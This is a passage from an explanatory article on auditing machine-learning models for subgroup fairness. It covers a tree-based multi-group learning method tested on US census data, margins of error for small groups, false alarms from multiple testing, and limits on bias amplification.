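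where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The model's error in each group is then at most twice this margin above the best simple predictor's. But the margin is far too cautious for most real data. With 54 groups, 1,000 simple predictors and δ = 0.05, it is more than 100 points for any group with fewer than about 8,700 examples, so no such group could ever get its own predictor. A margin of 5 points would require about 3.5 million examples. In the experiments, some groups with fewer than 3,000 examples did get their own predictors, so the margins must have been smaller. The evidence that the method works for new people therefore comes from the test results, not the theorem.

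### Results on census data

Deng and Hsu tested the algorithm on 12 datasets from the US census. Nine covered California, New York or Florida, and three combined 18 states. The models predicted whether people had a job, earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. For single states, the tree split people by race, then sex, then either age (54 groups) or education (66 groups). The trees for the combined data started with the state and had 342 or 450 groups.

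The researchers compared the algorithm with a single predictor for everyone, a separate predictor for each group, and Prepend, an older method that builds a list of exceptions without using the tree. They tested each method on a random 20% of the data and repeated this ten times.

The algorithm generally matched or beat all three alternatives. It helped most with very simple predictors, such as decision trees only two levels deep, and least with random forests and XGBoost, which already combine many trees. On the California employment data, using it with logistic regression gave lower errors in almost every group than a single random forest trained on everyone. The improvements were often smaller on other datasets, perhaps because the basic predictors were already close to the best possible.

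For logistic regression, the researchers also list which predictor each of the 36 smallest groups received in two of the California datasets. Each racial category contains six of these groups, defined by sex and age.

| Racial category | People in employment data | Groups with their own predictor | People in income data | Groups with their own predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 231,232 | 6 of 6 | 118,212 | 1 of 6 |
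| Asian or Pacific Islander | 58,147 | 6 of 6 | 31,039 | 1 of 6 |
| Other | 46,316 | 5 of 6 | 23,285 | 5 of 6 |
| Black | 18,831 | 4 of 6 | 8,656 | 0 of 6 |
| Two or more races | 17,978 | 3 of 6 | 7,410 | 3 of 6 |
| Native | 3,531 | 2 of 6 | 1,585 | 0 of 6 |

In the income data, the only white group with its own predictor was women aged 60 and over. The other five white groups shared a predictor trained on all white people. Prepend gave 28 of the 36 groups their own predictors, compared with 10 for the tree algorithm. It was less accurate than the tree algorithm for many groups, probably because it fitted chance patterns in small samples.

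An auditor can treat a replacement as a warning that the general predictor worked badly for a group. The lack of a replacement is harder to interpret. All six Native groups kept the general income predictor, but they had only 1,585 people in total. The predictor may have worked well for them, or there may have been too few people to show that it did not.

### How uncertainty grows as groups shrink

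The same difficulty affects any audit of small groups. If a model is wrong about a proportion p of the n people tested in a group, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a measured error rate of 20%, the margin of error is 2.5 points in a group of 1,000 and 11.1 points in a group of 50. The true rate is therefore probably between 17.5% and 22.5% in the larger group and between 9% and 31% in the smaller one.

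For very small groups, intervals from this formula contain the true value slightly less often than the intended 95% of the time. In simulations in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), intervals of this type contained it only 91.4% of the time for groups of 10. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson's interval, which is more reliable for small samples and gives 11% to 33% for the group of 50.

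A sample of 50 people is enough to detect a very large difference in miss rates. The model missed 60% of the 50 older women in the first table, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so their true miss rate is almost certainly well above the overall 20%. A group of the same size with a miss rate of 28% would be much harder to distinguish from the rest.

Some groups are too small for an audit to distinguish any disparity from chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many unfavourable decisions a group must receive before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If 30% of all people are rejected, a group of 10 needs at least six rejections. If 90% are rejected, a group needs at least 35 members to reach that threshold, even if all of them are rejected.

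A larger audit can still miss failures concentrated in a small group. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails 15% of the time for 1% of people and 2% of the time for everyone else, when the limit is 5%. An audit of 400 people approves the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does, because the overall failure rate is only about 2.1%. A random sample would need 31,200 people, including about 312 from the small group, to give that group its own guarantee. A job site could instead recruit extra testers from the group, as long as it reports their results separately or weights them correctly in the overall figures.

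### What an auditor can claim

The auditor should set a limit before the test, such as an error rate of 25%. If a group's whole interval is below the limit, the auditor can conclude that the model passes for that group. If the whole interval is above the limit, the auditor can conclude that the model fails. If the interval includes the limit, the result is unresolved. With a measured error rate of 20%, the model passes for the group of 1,000, but the result for the group of 50 is unresolved. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses intervals in a similar way to score the disparity between a group and everyone else. The score is zero if the interval includes zero, and otherwise the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A 12-point gap with an interval from 3 to 21 points scores 3.

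Unresolved results are common. In the September 2026 study of clinical models that included the simulations above, only 57 of 156 subgroups had enough people for an adequate test. *KAISEN* (2026), another clinical audit, found its largest gaps between combinations of race and insurance, but the researchers don't claim these gaps as findings because the smallest groups had 30 to 45 patients and no tests had been planned for them.

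Finding no significant difference between groups does not prove that a system treats them equally. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant. By that rule, a smaller test can make a system look fairer because it is less likely to detect differences. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the software chosen for a new national service has settings with no significant demographic variation. We would need the group sizes and confidence intervals to judge how reassuring that is.

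Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 54 tests at the usual 5% level on a model that treats everyone equally, about three will wrongly indicate a disparity. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it widens the margin of error for the group of 50 from 11 points to about 19. If the police software's false-match results were corrected for their six main tests, the difference between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the difference between women and men overall would not. An auditor can limit the loss of precision by naming a few important groups in advance.

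An auditor measuring the bias that a hierarchy adds should test the flat and hierarchical models on the same people. Suppose the flat model misses 10 of 50 older women and the hierarchical model misses 16. If the hierarchical model alone misses seven of these women and the flat model alone misses one, an exact McNemar test on those eight gives a p-value of 0.07, so even this 12-point increase in the miss rate is inconclusive. Repeated training runs would show whether the increase was specific to one run, but they would not make up for having only 50 women in the test.

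### Choosing the groups

Someone has to decide which groups to list, and no list can cover every group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Nesting restricts the list further, because groups that overlap without either containing the other, such as "women" and "older people", can't both be in the same tree. A tree that splits by race, then sex, then age contains "older white women" but not "women", so the auditor has to calculate the results for all women separately.

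Other methods allow groups to overlap freely, but their guarantees may require far more data. For the method in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026), the amount of data required grows with 1/γ² for a group that makes up a share γ of the population. If each person belongs to only a few listed groups, as in a shallow tree, the requirement grows with 1/γ. For a group that makes up 1% of people, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

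The site must also know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and whenever it uses the model. Privacy rules or the law may prevent this, especially since the tree algorithm can apply different predictors to people based on their ethnicity, gender or age. An auditor who only tests a finished model needs this information just for the test set.

The experiments also involved only yes-or-no questions. Pairing 54 groups of people with ESCO's 3,039 job titles would give more than 164,000 combinations, most with few people or none. The job site could realistically audit nested groups only for broad fields and its largest occupations.

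### Low excess error does not prevent amplification

Multi-group learning limits how much worse a model can be than the best simple predictor, but that predictor may amplify bias. In the earlier example of profiles that show only gender, the most accurate model widened a 50-point gap between men and women to 100 points. That model would meet the multi-group standard perfectly for both groups.

The model's actual error rates set a loose limit on amplification. Because a group's predicted share can't differ from its true share by more than its error rate, the gap between two groups can't grow by more than the sum of their error rates. In that example, error rates of 40% for men and 10% for women allow the full increase of 50 points. With rates of 3% and 2%, the gap could grow by at most 5 points. When error rates are larger, the auditor has to measure amplification directly in each pair of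 nested groups, along with the true-positive and false-positive rates used in equalized odds.
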